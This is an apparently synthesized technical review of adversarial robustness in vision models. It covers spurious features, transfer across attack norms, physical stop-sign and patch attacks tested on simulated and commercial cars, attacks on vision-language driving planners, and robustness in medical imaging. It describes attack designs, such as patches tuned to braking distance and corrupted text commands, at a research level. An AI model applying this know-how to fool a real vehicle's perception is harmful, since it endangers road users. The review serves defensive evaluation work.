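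Their linear model predicts a number $y$ as a weighted sum $\theta\cdot x$ of its input features. For an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm, the worst squared error is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big(y-\theta\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-\theta\cdot x|+\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The attacker's effect therefore depends on the size of the weights, which is measured differently for each type of attacker. For an $\ell_1$ attacker, whose budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, it is the largest absolute weight. For an $\ell_2$ attacker, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and for an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, it is the sum of the absolute weights.

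Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value in the training data. A model would then make the same predictions on that data whether it gave the core feature a weight of 1 or each feature a weight of one half. Splitting the weight halves the effect of an $\ell_1$ attacker and reduces that of an $\ell_2$ attacker by 29%, but makes no difference to an $\ell_\infty$ attacker. Training against $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacks therefore favours the split, and the model will do badly wherever the two features differ.

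Suppose the spurious feature is always three times as large as the core one. A weight of one third on the spurious feature alone gives the same predictions as a weight of one on the core feature alone, and cuts an $\ell_\infty$ attacker's effect by two thirds. So $\ell_\infty$ training also increases reliance on spurious features, but only when their scale is larger than that of the core features.

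Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet with $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks, using five attack budgets for each norm. On ImageNet-C, where corruptions affect both object and background, these models kept about the same share of their clean accuracy as standard models. They kept a smaller share than standard models on ObjectNet, which contains household objects photographed at odd angles and in unusual places. Dividing by clean accuracy only roughly corrects for differences in clean accuracy, because less accurate standard models might also keep a smaller share on ObjectNet.

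Experiments that swap the background are more direct. In ImageNet-9, moving objects from a background of their own class to one from a random class caused a larger loss of accuracy than in standard models for nine of the ten $\ell_2$-trained models and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$-trained ones. One ResNet-50 trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 had a relative loss of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the standard version. In Waterbirds, most training pictures show land birds over land and water birds over water. When the backgrounds were reversed, all ten $\ell_2$-trained models and six of the $\ell_\infty$-trained ones lost more accuracy than standard models. The pictures are composites, but the effect was stronger for $\ell_2$ training, as in the linear model.

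Adding noise separately to objects and backgrounds gave a similar result. On RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, both kinds of adversarial training made models less sensitive to the object relative to the background. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which has 1,000 classes, only $\ell_2$ training did. The researchers suggest that spurious features have a smaller scale when a dataset has many classes with varied backgrounds.

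A spurious feature can improve a model's robust accuracy. In an experiment with CIFAR-10 images tinted according to class, models did better under attack when the tints in their training data predicted the class more reliably, as long as the test images had the same tints. A good score under attack may therefore depend partly on a shortcut that will fail in other conditions.

The effect isn't inevitable. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied a classifier trained on artificial data that had been perturbed with the help of another classifier. With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, reliance on the spurious feature fell when that feature matched the label only moderately often, and also when it matched very often, provided the core feature was easier to learn. A developer rarely knows these properties of a real dataset, so would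 have to test the model on images where the suspected shortcut fails. Conversely, as *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out, a feature that fails under a tiny attack may survive other kinds of change.

### From one attack to another

Robustness doesn't carry over reliably even between attacks. In the artificial problem described earlier, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse 10,000 weak features but not the reliable one, which is right 95% of the time. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a total budget of 2 can reverse the reliable feature, but would need a budget of 600 to move all the weak ones by 0.06.

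A classifier that relies on the reliable feature therefore has an accuracy of 95% against the $\ell_\infty$ attacker and 0% against the $\ell_1$ attacker. One that relies on the weak features has accuracies of about 0.1% and 99.9%, respectively. Tramèr and Boneh proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that, for a simple problem, robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks does not carry over to $\ell_1$ attacks or rotations, or vice versa.

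Models from the RobustBench leaderboard have the same weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten of them under several norms. Their average robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower than under $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone, and their accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. For the $\ell_\infty$-trained models it examined in detail, $\ell_1$ attacks were consistently the most damaging.

This suggests that $\ell_\infty$ training may not protect against stickers, which also make large changes to a few pixels. In a 224 by 224 colour image, a patch that covers 2.4% of the pixels and changes each value by half the brightness range has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 30, while the largest change within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 6.

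Attackers can also make changes that are not bounded by a norm, such as shifting colours or bending shapes. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built four new attacks and found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks not used in training.

### 706 robust models on unfamiliar images

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of transfer, evaluating 706 robust models in *OODRobustBench*. They attacked the models on shifted images, which were either corrupted or newly collected, and tried six unforeseen attacks on ordinary test images. The average ImageNet model lost 27 points of robust accuracy on the shifted images and 22 under the unforeseen attacks.

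Models that were more robust on the original test usually remained more robust elsewhere. For CIFAR-10 models trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the researchers fitted a line to each relationship. These lines give the following predictions:

| Test | Predicted robust accuracy for a model with 60% on the original test | Gain from 10 more points on the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar attack, newly collected images | 32% | 6.4 points |
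| Familiar attack, corrupted images | 43% | 7.9 points |
| Larger budget or different norm, original images | 53% | 6.6 points |
| Attacks outside the norms, original images | 23% | 3.7 points |

The first three lines fit almost perfectly, but the last explains only 62% of the variation. So progress on the standard test partly carries over. It carries over least to attacks outside the norms, which probably include many that a real attacker would choose. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues predict that current methods can reach at most 43% robust accuracy on shifted images.

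Some models also fail in ways that the general trend does not show. One lost 46 points of robust accuracy when the researchers added Gaussian noise to the images before attacking them, compared with an average loss of 9 points. Fog and contrast again caused large losses, averaging 30 and 32 points.

Better training may reduce these losses. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) adapts a large pretrained model using less memory than full adversarial training. On three of five benchmarks, its method kept a larger share of clean accuracy under shift than full adversarial training did.

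### Covering several threats at once

One direct approach is to train against several norms together. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) does this with several expert networks and a router that controls how they are combined for each image. It reports union accuracy, the share of images a model classifies correctly under all of $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The method reached 39.7% on ImageNet-100, compared with 37.5% for the better of two earlier methods, and 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.9%.

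These improvements are real but small, and the ImageNet-100 model had a clean accuracy of only 73.6%. The standard ResNet-18 in Kireev and colleagues' experiments scored 86.6% on a dataset of the same name, though the two datasets may use different classes.

Combining robustness to attacks with robustness to corruptions looks more promising, at least on small images. *OODRobustBench* includes CIFAR-10 models built for each kind of robustness. The figures below are the percentages of images classified correctly, and "shifted images" is the average of the results on corrupted and newly collected images.

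| Model | Clean | Shifted images | $\ell_\infty$ attack | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust to the $\ell_\infty$ attack | 93.3 | 76.0 | 70.8 | 35.8 |
| Mixture of a standard and a robust network | 95.2 | 79.1 | 69.5 | 46.7 |
| Built for corruptions, from Kireev's group | 94.8 | 80.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Built for corruptions, from another group | 96.6 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The models built for corruptions have almost no resistance to attacks, even though Kireev's group used a form of adversarial training. Training with the perturbation budgets that work best for corruptions doesn't protect against a normal attack, because those budgets are too small. The mixture scores only 1 to 4 points below the corruption models on shifted images, and it resists the attack on most ordinary images. However, mixtures can be hard to attack properly, so its lead under unforeseen attacks may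 be partly an artefact of the test.

Some defences cover two threats because they work regardless of what caused the change. For example, the guarantee from Saxena and colleagues' masking method holds for any change inside a small square, whether an attacker's patch or a lump of mud. But it does not hold in fog, which covers the whole image.

A more ambitious idea is to replace the norm with a measure that treats harmless and harmful changes differently. Muthukumar and colleagues propose one called Projected Displacement. For each image they use the training data to find unsafe directions, in which a large enough change would turn the image into a member of another class. In simplified form, the threat of a perturbation $\delta$ is its greatest extent along any of these directions:

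$$d_{\mathrm{PD}}(x,\delta)\approx\max_{u\in U(x)}\ \delta\cdot u$$

Here $U(x)$ is the set of unsafe directions, each scaled to length 1. A change with an $\ell_2$ norm of 10 has a threat of 10 if it points along an unsafe direction, 5 if it is 60 degrees away from the nearest one, and 0 if it is at right angles to all of them. A single budget could therefore include heavy noise or blur and still exclude a change that turns one object into another.

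In the researchers' experiments, the measure separated safe from unsafe changes about as well as DreamSim, a neural network that estimates how similar two images look to people. The researchers also adapted AutoAttack to use the measure, so developers can test existing models against the new budget.

Projected Displacement defines the changes a model should withstand but doesn't make the model robust to them, and a budget that allows heavy blur may be much harder to meet than the usual ones. The threat model also depends on training examples that show where one class ends and another begins. It doesn't cover patients from a new hospital, because their scans are new images rather than altered versions of old ones.

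## Whether a fooled vision model makes a car drive dangerously

A detector that misses a stop sign in most frames may still find it often enough for the car to stop. Most attack results so far come from testing the vision model on its own. Closed-loop tests show whether the model's errors lead to dangerous driving, because in these tests the car acts on the model's output and its movement determines what the camera records next. Researchers run nearly all closed-loop tests in simulators.

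### Stop signs that fooled the detector but not the car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested three published stop-sign attacks on four detectors. They printed the altered signs at full size, stood them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, measuring the detection rate over each stretch of about five metres. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections of the sign to match the measured rates. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from the open-source driving system Baidu Apollo, and standard speed and steering controllers.

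The attacks hid the sign in an average of 5% to 71% of frames, depending on the attack and the detector. But at 25, 30 and 35 mph, they caused no violations wherever the car stopped reliably for an unaltered sign.

The 71% is partly an artefact of using YOLO v2, an older detector that couldn't find even an unaltered sign more than 20 metres away. The average counts those distant misses as successful attacks, so an unaltered sign would score about 66% by the same measure.

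Tracking explains much of the remaining gap. Apollo's tracker starts following a sign once the detector has found it in four consecutive frames, and drops it only after six consecutive misses. If an attack hides the sign in a share $q$ of frames and the misses are independent, the chance that six given frames are all misses is $q^6$. One attack hid the sign in 9.6% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph had to brake. At that rate, the chance is less than one in a million. An attack would have to hide the sign in 89% of frames to have an even chance.

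The simulation may have made the tracker look better than it is. Deleting detections at random makes the misses independent, but a real patch that works from a particular angle will probably cause several misses in a row.

The result also depends on how hard the car can brake. At speed $v$ and deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph, 15 from 30 mph and 20 from 35 mph. At a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared, it needs 36 metres to stop from 35 mph, so it has to detect the sign much earlier. With gentle braking, one of the attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source system. With hard braking, it caused none with either set of settings. A wet or icy road also lengthens the stopping distance, so bad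 weather could make an attack more dangerous even if the weather doesn't affect the camera.

### Designing the attack around braking distance

Wang and colleagues then designed new patches for the same attacks. Earlier designers had trained their patches equally on large and small images of the sign, but a car approaching at constant speed records many more frames in which the sign looks small. The number of frames in which it appears about $s$ pixels wide is proportional to $1/s^2$, so there are four times as many at 30 pixels as at 60. The team trained the new patches to match this distribution, leaving out distances at which the car could no longer stop in time and those at which the detector would miss the sign even without a patch.

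The table compares the original and redesigned patches. "Sign hidden" is the share of frames in which the model misses the sign at the distances that matter for stopping, averaged over the speeds tested.

| Attack | Detector | Sign hidden | Speed | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers from Eykholt's group | YOLO v2 | 33% → 85% | 25 mph | 0% → 100% |
| A 2022 attack | YOLO v3 | 34% → 66% | 25 mph | 0% → 40% |
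| | | | 30 mph | 0% → 100% |
| The same attack | YOLO v5 | 27% → 57% | 25 mph | 0% → 10% |
| | | | 30 mph | 0% → 80% |
| | | | 35 mph | 0% → 100% |

The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. Over all distances, the share of frames in which the sign was hidden rose only from 55% to 74%, so someone relying on the usual component-level score would have had little warning of the increase in violations. Each cell is based on ten runs, and the attacker knew the detector's internals. The 10% figure at 25 mph also required a further change to the patch.

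The redesigned patch for YOLO v5 caused violations in about 98% of runs at 35 mph across three tracker settings and two braking rates. One of those trackers keeps tracking a sign through up to 40 consecutive missed detections. This probably didn't help, because the tracker starts only after four consecutive detections. If a patch hides a distant sign in half the frames, any four given consecutive frames have only a 6% chance of starting a track. Tracking can therefore protect a car once it has found the sign, but it can delay the car's response before then.

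An older attack on pedestrian detection, a T-shirt with a printed pattern, led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs with its original pattern and 82% with a redesigned one. The original shirt hid its wearer from YOLO v2 in 86% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. The finding that earlier attacks had no effect on driving therefore applies to the stop-sign attacks but not to attacks in general.

### Attacks on cars people can buy

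Wang also led a test on real cars, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). The researchers borrowed or rented four recent models from leading US brands. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, with one car doing both. Carmakers keep their vision models secret, so the researchers designed each attack on a public detector and tested whether it also worked on the car. Three attacks, two public detectors and five sign-reading functions gave 30 combinations.

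Of these, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average published rate of 51.6% for the attacks when transferred to other models. The published rates were also a poor predictor of which attack would work. One of the successful attacks had a published rate of 18.9%, while the attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

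Owners of the vulnerable car are at risk despite the low average, because the same printed sign would probably fool every car of that model. The researchers reported the weakness to the car's manufacturer.

None of the cars was driving itself, and the researchers judged success by whether the sign appeared on the dashboard. They drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in sunshine. Three failures in three runs are also weak evidence about any single combination, since the true success rate could still be as high as 63% (at 95% confidence). The evidence that these attacks rarely transfer to commercial cars is stronger because it comes from 28 combinations.

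### How remembering a sign changes the odds

The researchers also found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is removed. They showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A tracker typically discards an object within three seconds, but these cars stored the sign until they had passed its location.

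An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed every time the car could commit it to memory, while one who wants to fake a sign has to succeed only once. If there are $m$ independent chances and the attack works with probability $x$ on each, then

$$P(\text{hide})=x^m,\qquad P(\text{fake})=1-(1-x)^m$$

If a vision model has 20 independent chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time on each chance has only a 12% probability of hiding it on all 20. An attack that makes the model detect a fake sign 10% of the time on each chance has an 88% probability of succeeding at least once.

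The assumption of independence may not hold, because successive frames show nearly the same scene under the same light. If all 20 chances succeeded or failed together, hiding would succeed 90% of the time and faking 10%. The true rates are probably between those for full independence and those for full dependence.

The number of chances a car has to detect the sign is also uncertain. The experiment showed that a one-second view is enough for a car to store a sign in memory, but a single frame might be enough too. A car at 30 mph covers the last 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds. That allows about two chances if storing the sign takes a second, and about 45 if it takes one frame at 20 frames a second. If the attack has a 90% probability of hiding the sign at each chance, it keeps the sign hidden throughout the approach 79% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second.

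Wang and colleagues rescored published attacks on public detectors, averaging over this range of memory times and three speeds. The success rates for hiding a sign fell from 57% to 7%, from 87% to 45% and from 48% to 5%. This calculation understates the risk for braking, because it counts an attack as failed even if the sign is first recognised five metres away. The dashboard would show the sign correctly, but a car at 35 mph would need about 20 metres to stop.

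Sign memory doesn't fully explain why the attacks failed on commercial cars either. The car without it resisted every attack, while two attacks fooled a car that had it. The attacks may have transferred poorly to unfamiliar models.

Memory also makes false signs more of a problem. When the researchers rescored one older attack method against detectors it wasn't designed for, hiding a stop sign worked 12% of the time and faking one worked 64%. Developers who add memory to protect against hidden signs should therefore test how easily an attacker can create false ones.

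### When other modules overrule the model

A driving agent is a complete program that turns sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three agents (TCP, NEAT and Rails) in the CARLA simulator. The attacker knew the vision model's internals but could not change the GPS signal or the agent's code.

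Patches on the road brought all three agents to a halt. A patch of random noise had no effect on TCP, and neither did a patch made without correcting for the simulator's lighting. The researchers switched off lighting effects on the final patches, so real sunlight might weaken the attack.

Steering attacks on the driving agents TCP and NEAT failed. One patch was meant to send the car into the opposite lane, and another to make it miss a right turn. The patches changed the models' planned direction, but the cars stayed on course. Both agents have a rule that steers the car towards the next GPS target on the route if the model's planned path points in a very different direction.

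When the researchers disabled TCP's rules, the attack pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT kept turning correctly without its rules, probably because of its PID controller, which uses a standard feedback method to convert a planned path into steering commands. Wong and colleagues calculated that GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

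The GPS rules gave the agents a separate source of information about where to steer. But all three agents relied on cameras and had no LiDAR, so they had no separate way to check whether the road ahead was clear. This may be why the stopping attacks worked. The simulator recorded the stops as failures to finish the route, but on a motorway, a sudden stop could cause a crash. GPS rules can also cause errors when there is no attack, according to earlier work that Wong and colleagues cite.

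### Blurred cameras in closed-loop driving

LiDAR did not prevent failures when *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested Transfuser and Interfuser, two agents that combine cameras with LiDAR, on a 1,130-metre route in CARLA. The attacks altered only the camera images. One simulated the blur that an attacker could cause by using sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. A collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light by 0.7.

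| Blurred frames | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| One in 11 | 36 | 70 |
| One in 4 | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

Even occasional blur had serious effects. Transfuser's score of 36 corresponds to a completed route with two vehicle collisions. Interfuser's score barely changed when one frame in 11 was blurred, but its driving became more dangerous. It finished the route but ran a red light, whereas without blur it committed no offences but drove so slowly that it ran out of time.

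A low score doesn't always mean dangerous driving. Severe electromagnetic interference, which adds coloured strips to the image, cut Transfuser's score to 0.26, but the car got stuck after about three metres and committed no penalised offences.

The interference results were erratic, and some attacked runs scored higher than the run without an attack. Because the test used only one route, small differences are weak evidence. The blur results are more convincing because both agents did worse as more frames were blurred. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's smaller losses to a safety controller that restricts its actions, but it did not prevent near-total failure when every frame was blurred.

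They also built a detector for the three kinds of attack they tested, and it classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. But they had trained it on the same kinds of attack, and they assumed that the attacker didn't know about the detector. If the car stops when the detector raises an alarm, an attacker who only wants to stop the car may still succeed.

### Planners and vision-language models

Many newer systems plan directly from camera images, which may leave fewer separate modules to catch an error. Successful attacks on these systems also don't always lead to collisions. In *Off the Rails*, one patch counted as successful against all four planners on a single recording, and it doubled the collision rate of two of them, from 16.7% to 33.3%. The test used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a short planned path without giving the planner new images as the car moves, so it can't show whether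 the planner would have recovered.

Vision-language driving models can make errors that last long enough to get past a simple filter. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, put patches on simulated bus shelters and billboards. With a patch present, three models recommended the attacker's unsafe action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without one. On average, the errors lasted six to eight consecutive frames, sampled half a second apart.

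A filter that waits for three to five matching frames would therefore accept the wrong action. At 30 km/h, the speed in the pedestrian test, the car travels about 25 metres in three seconds but could stop within about 6 metres by braking hard, so the error could last for the whole braking distance. But Fernandez and colleagues counted unsafe recommendations, not crashes, and a separate emergency-braking system might still have stopped the car.

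*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) measured both the planned path and collisions for two of NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models in closed-loop simulation. The attack corrupted the text commands with scrambled words, odd capitals and typing errors, and left the images unchanged. It pushed the car's path significantly off course in 72% of runs for one model and 48% for the other, but added about three or four collisions over 50 short driving clips. Most changes of path evidently didn't lead to a crash, although that many extra crashes would be unacceptable on the road.

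An incorrect distance may be harder for a tracker to correct than a missed object. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the model that OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, uses to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. For vehicles within 20 metres, the model's average error was 34 metres under a strong attack and 0.3 metres under random noise.

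Randomly altering the images before they reached the model reduced the error caused by the attack to 5 metres, but it also produced an error of −21 metres for vehicles 60 to 80 metres away. The negative sign presumably means the model placed them too close, which could make a car brake unnecessarily. Chen and colleagues did not test the model in closed-loop driving, so neither error shows how the car would behave.

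### Bad weather on the same terms

There are few closed-loop tests of bad weather to compare with these attacks. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) reports that simulated snow cut one detector's average precision from 29.8 to 2.1 out of 100, and fog cut it to 18.0. But the paper's system-level tests changed how other vehicles behaved, not the weather, so they don't show whether the loss of precision would cause crashes.

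The best direct evidence is the lane-keeping experiment by Lambertenghi and colleagues, in which artificial snow made most drives fail in one simulator and very few in the other. The blur that Sahu and colleagues simulated is also a useful comparison, since a faulty stabiliser could blur images in a similar way without an attacker. These results suggest that degraded images can disrupt driving as badly as a patch, but the effect varies a lot between systems.

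Weather and attacks affect safeguards differently. Fog affects every frame, so a tracker can't rely on the next one being clear. But fog isn't timed to hide a particular sign until it is too late to brake, and a car can often detect poor visibility. Suppose fog prevents the detector from finding stop signs more than 15 metres away. With hard braking, a car would stop in time from 25 mph but not from 35 mph. Slowing down is therefore an effective safeguard in fog, but a car that detects no attack has no reason to slow down.

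### Whether safeguards make robust models less urgent

These results could mean that tracking, memory and GPS rules already prevent most harm, so a robust vision model is less urgent. The commercial tests support this most directly, because the cars had whatever safeguards their makers had installed. The results could instead mean that earlier attackers did not target the whole system. The redesigned stop-sign patches support this explanation, because they caused violations in a simulated car with the same kind of tracker and controls.

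The most informative experiment would be to test a commercial car against a patch designed around braking distance. Wang's test of commercial cars did not include such a patch because it covered only attacks that had already worked on models they weren't designed for. The attack in *Beyond Crash* (2026) has a more ambitious goal, which is to steer a car all the way to a destination the attacker chooses. It has been tested in simulation and on a small physical vehicle.

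For now, the evidence supports relying on safeguards to stop attacks copied from published papers, but not to stop a capable attacker who knows the vehicle. Such attackers may be rare, and most developers can't retrain a model against every possible patch. They can make the robustness they do add more useful by measuring it at distances where the car still has time to act. At 35 mph, better detection at 25 metres could prevent a violation, but the same improvement at 10 metres would come too late.

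Tracking can also reduce the harm when a defence makes a detector less accurate. If the detector misses an unaltered sign in 6% of frames instead of 1%, and the misses are independent, six misses in a row remain extremely unlikely. But if the extra misses all come from the same few signs, the car may fail to stop at those signs every time. The drop in clean accuracy can be the same in both cases, so developers need to test the defended model on whole approaches to a junction as well as on separate images.

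## What robustness costs and gains in medical images

A car's camera records a stop sign many times as the car approaches, so a single missed detection may do no harm. A diagnostic model often has only one X-ray to work with, so a loss of accuracy affects patients more directly, although a radiologist may catch the model's mistakes. The possible gains also look larger in medicine. In one experiment, adversarial training more than doubled a model's accuracy on degraded retinal scans.

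### Separating robust from nonrobust features

Coenraad Mouton and colleagues published that experiment in April 2026 in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. They used five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images: tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). For each task, they trained a standard model, an adversarially trained model that had to rely mainly on robust features, and a model that could learn only from nonrobust features.

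The nonrobust-only model needs training images in which nothing but nonrobust features predicts the label. The researchers made them as follows:

1. Train a standard model and keep the training images that it classifies correctly.
2. Pick a class at random for each image, then search for a change of at most 4/255 per pixel that makes the model output that class.
3. Relabel the altered image with the randomly chosen class.
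4. Train a new model on the relabelled images and test it on ordinary images with their true labels.

Suppose an image shows a kidney and the random class is "liver". The altered image still looks like a kidney to a radiologist, so the features a person would recognise are paired with a random label. Only the faint patterns that the first model associates with livers match the new label. If the new model does better than chance on ordinary images, it must have learned from those patterns, and they must also occur in images of real livers.

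The new models beat guessing on all five tasks. Scores are balanced accuracies, the average of a model's accuracy on each class. Nonrobust features alone gave 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%. On chest X-rays they gave 81.62%, only about two points below the adversarially trained model's 83.68%.

Mouton and colleagues used TRADES for adversarial training, also with a budget of 4/255. They tested the models with AutoAttack and with corrupted images from the MedMNIST-C benchmark. The table shows the two tasks with the largest reported changes.

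| Task | Training | Clean | Corrupted | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Standard | 88.55 | 24.89 | 0 |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.08 | 45.78 | 57.45 |
| Retinal scans | Standard | 82.90 | 27.72 | 0 |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.60 | 60.90 | 59.00 |

Across the five tasks, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 12 points. Under attack, the adversarially trained models were 57% to 74% accurate, while the standard models got almost everything wrong. Adversarial training also improved accuracy on corrupted images in every task except chest X-rays. In that task, even the model with only nonrobust features did well on corrupted images, so those features can survive blur and noise in some tasks.

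On tissue slides, the adversarially trained model did worse on corrupted images than under attack. The corruptions can change an image by far more than the 4/255 perturbation budget used in training. Doubling that budget to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy slightly further and did not change the overall pattern.

The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, all the models used one network design, and software produced the corruptions. The researchers also didn't train any model with augmentation aimed at those corruptions, and they acknowledge that doing so could shrink the gap. This omission matters a lot because many interventions would look good compared with the standard retinal model, which scored 27.72% on corrupted images when guessing among four classes would give 25%.

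### How badly standard models do on degraded scans

Standard models have done much better in other tests. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) uses corruptions that imitate the faults typical of each kind of image, such as air bubbles on tissue slides, speckle in ultrasound and dark corners in photographs of skin. The benchmark covers 12 datasets, with five levels of severity for each corruption.

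They tested networks on images of 224 by 224 pixels, starting from models pretrained on ImageNet. Averaged over the 12 datasets, corruption lowered the balanced accuracy of ResNet-50 from 75.4% to 56.2%, and that of a vision transformer from 78.9% to 72.0%. The losses were 19 and 7 points, compared with 64 and 55 for the standard models in the table above. This comparison is rough because the average includes other tasks, but the transformer kept most of its accuracy without any robustness training.

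*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) reports even smaller losses for models trained on few images, at most about four points on blood cells, tissue slides and breast ultrasound. Most of these models were much less accurate to begin with, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

Di Salvo and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on images with the corruptions added. Its average AUC on corrupted images, on a scale where 100 is perfect, rose from 84.1 to 93.3. For retinal scans, it rose from 89.3 to 98.5. However, the training and test images had the same kinds of corruption. When the researchers left each category of corruption out of training in turn and tested on it, the average gain fell from 9.2 points to 4.0. Training with RandAugment, a generic set of image alterations, raised the average AUC by 3.9 points.

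Augmentation designed for medical images therefore helps most when the developer correctly anticipates the fault. The paper reports the gains on corrupted images but not the effect on clean accuracy. On photographs, similar training usually reduced clean accuracy only slightly, so augmentation is a strong alternative to adversarial training for a clinic worried mainly about image quality.

A clinic would also want to know how often a poor image leads to an error. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates the probability that a model stays correct under a randomly drawn corruption. Of the standard models tested on PathMNIST, ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 90.68% on clean images. Its probability of staying correct was 77% under changes in colour saturation, 66% when the image was out of focus and 40% under motion blur. ResNet-50 was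 more accurate on clean images but about the same under motion blur, at 41%.

The study follows the PRBench protocol of Zhang and colleagues, which leaves out images that the model already got wrong, so ResNet-18 would correctly classify only about 36% of all slides under motion blur. The study didn't test any robust training, so it doesn't measure any resulting loss of accuracy. It also didn't base the strength of the corruptions on hospital records, so the 40% figure doesn't estimate the model's accuracy on the blurred slides a laboratory produces.

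Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) found blur to be one of the milder problems. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, they tested 12 pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on tissue slides. They searched for the most damaging version of each image change at a range of strengths and averaged the resulting AUCs. The averages were roughly 0.8 to 1.0 for blur, rotation and cropping, but 0.4 to 0.6 for noise, brightness and compression, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models and the strengths of blur differed from those in the probabilistic study, so a laboratory can't assume either ranking applies to its own system.

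### Training against attacks and poor contrast together

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, tried to get both kinds of robustness from one training method. If $\delta^*$ is the perturbation found by PGD and $g(x)$ is an augmented copy of the image, the method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(g(x)),\,f_\theta(x+\delta^*)\big)\Big]$$

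The left-hand term is the adversarial training loss, and JSD is the consistency term from AugMix, applied here to the clean, augmented and attacked versions.

The accuracy cost varied between the three datasets:

- On 6,432 chest X-rays, none of the methods that trained on attacked images lowered clean accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training was 3 to 5 points more accurate than the combined method under stronger attacks, but it handled a change in contrast poorly.
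- On 9,173 mammograms of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the combined method improved clean accuracy and was the most robust against all but the strongest attacks.
- On 3,119 ultrasound frames, both adversarial training and the combined method lowered clean accuracy. The combined method still got over 70% right under the strongest attack, compared with about 30% for an earlier combination of AugMix and adversarial training.

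The mammogram result seems to contradict the small-image experiments, possibly because the training budget was only 0.15. If that is an $\ell_2$ budget on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, spreading it evenly over the image changes each pixel by less than a twentieth of a brightness level. The usual budget of 4/255 allows changes a hundred times as large. Defending against such a weak attacker should reduce accuracy only slightly. The X-ray result is stronger evidence that robustness reduces accuracy only slightly, because the same calculation gives a change of one or two brightness levels per pixel.

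The only distribution shift tested was a change in contrast, and the combined method's training had included such changes. The method might do much less well on images from another hospital.

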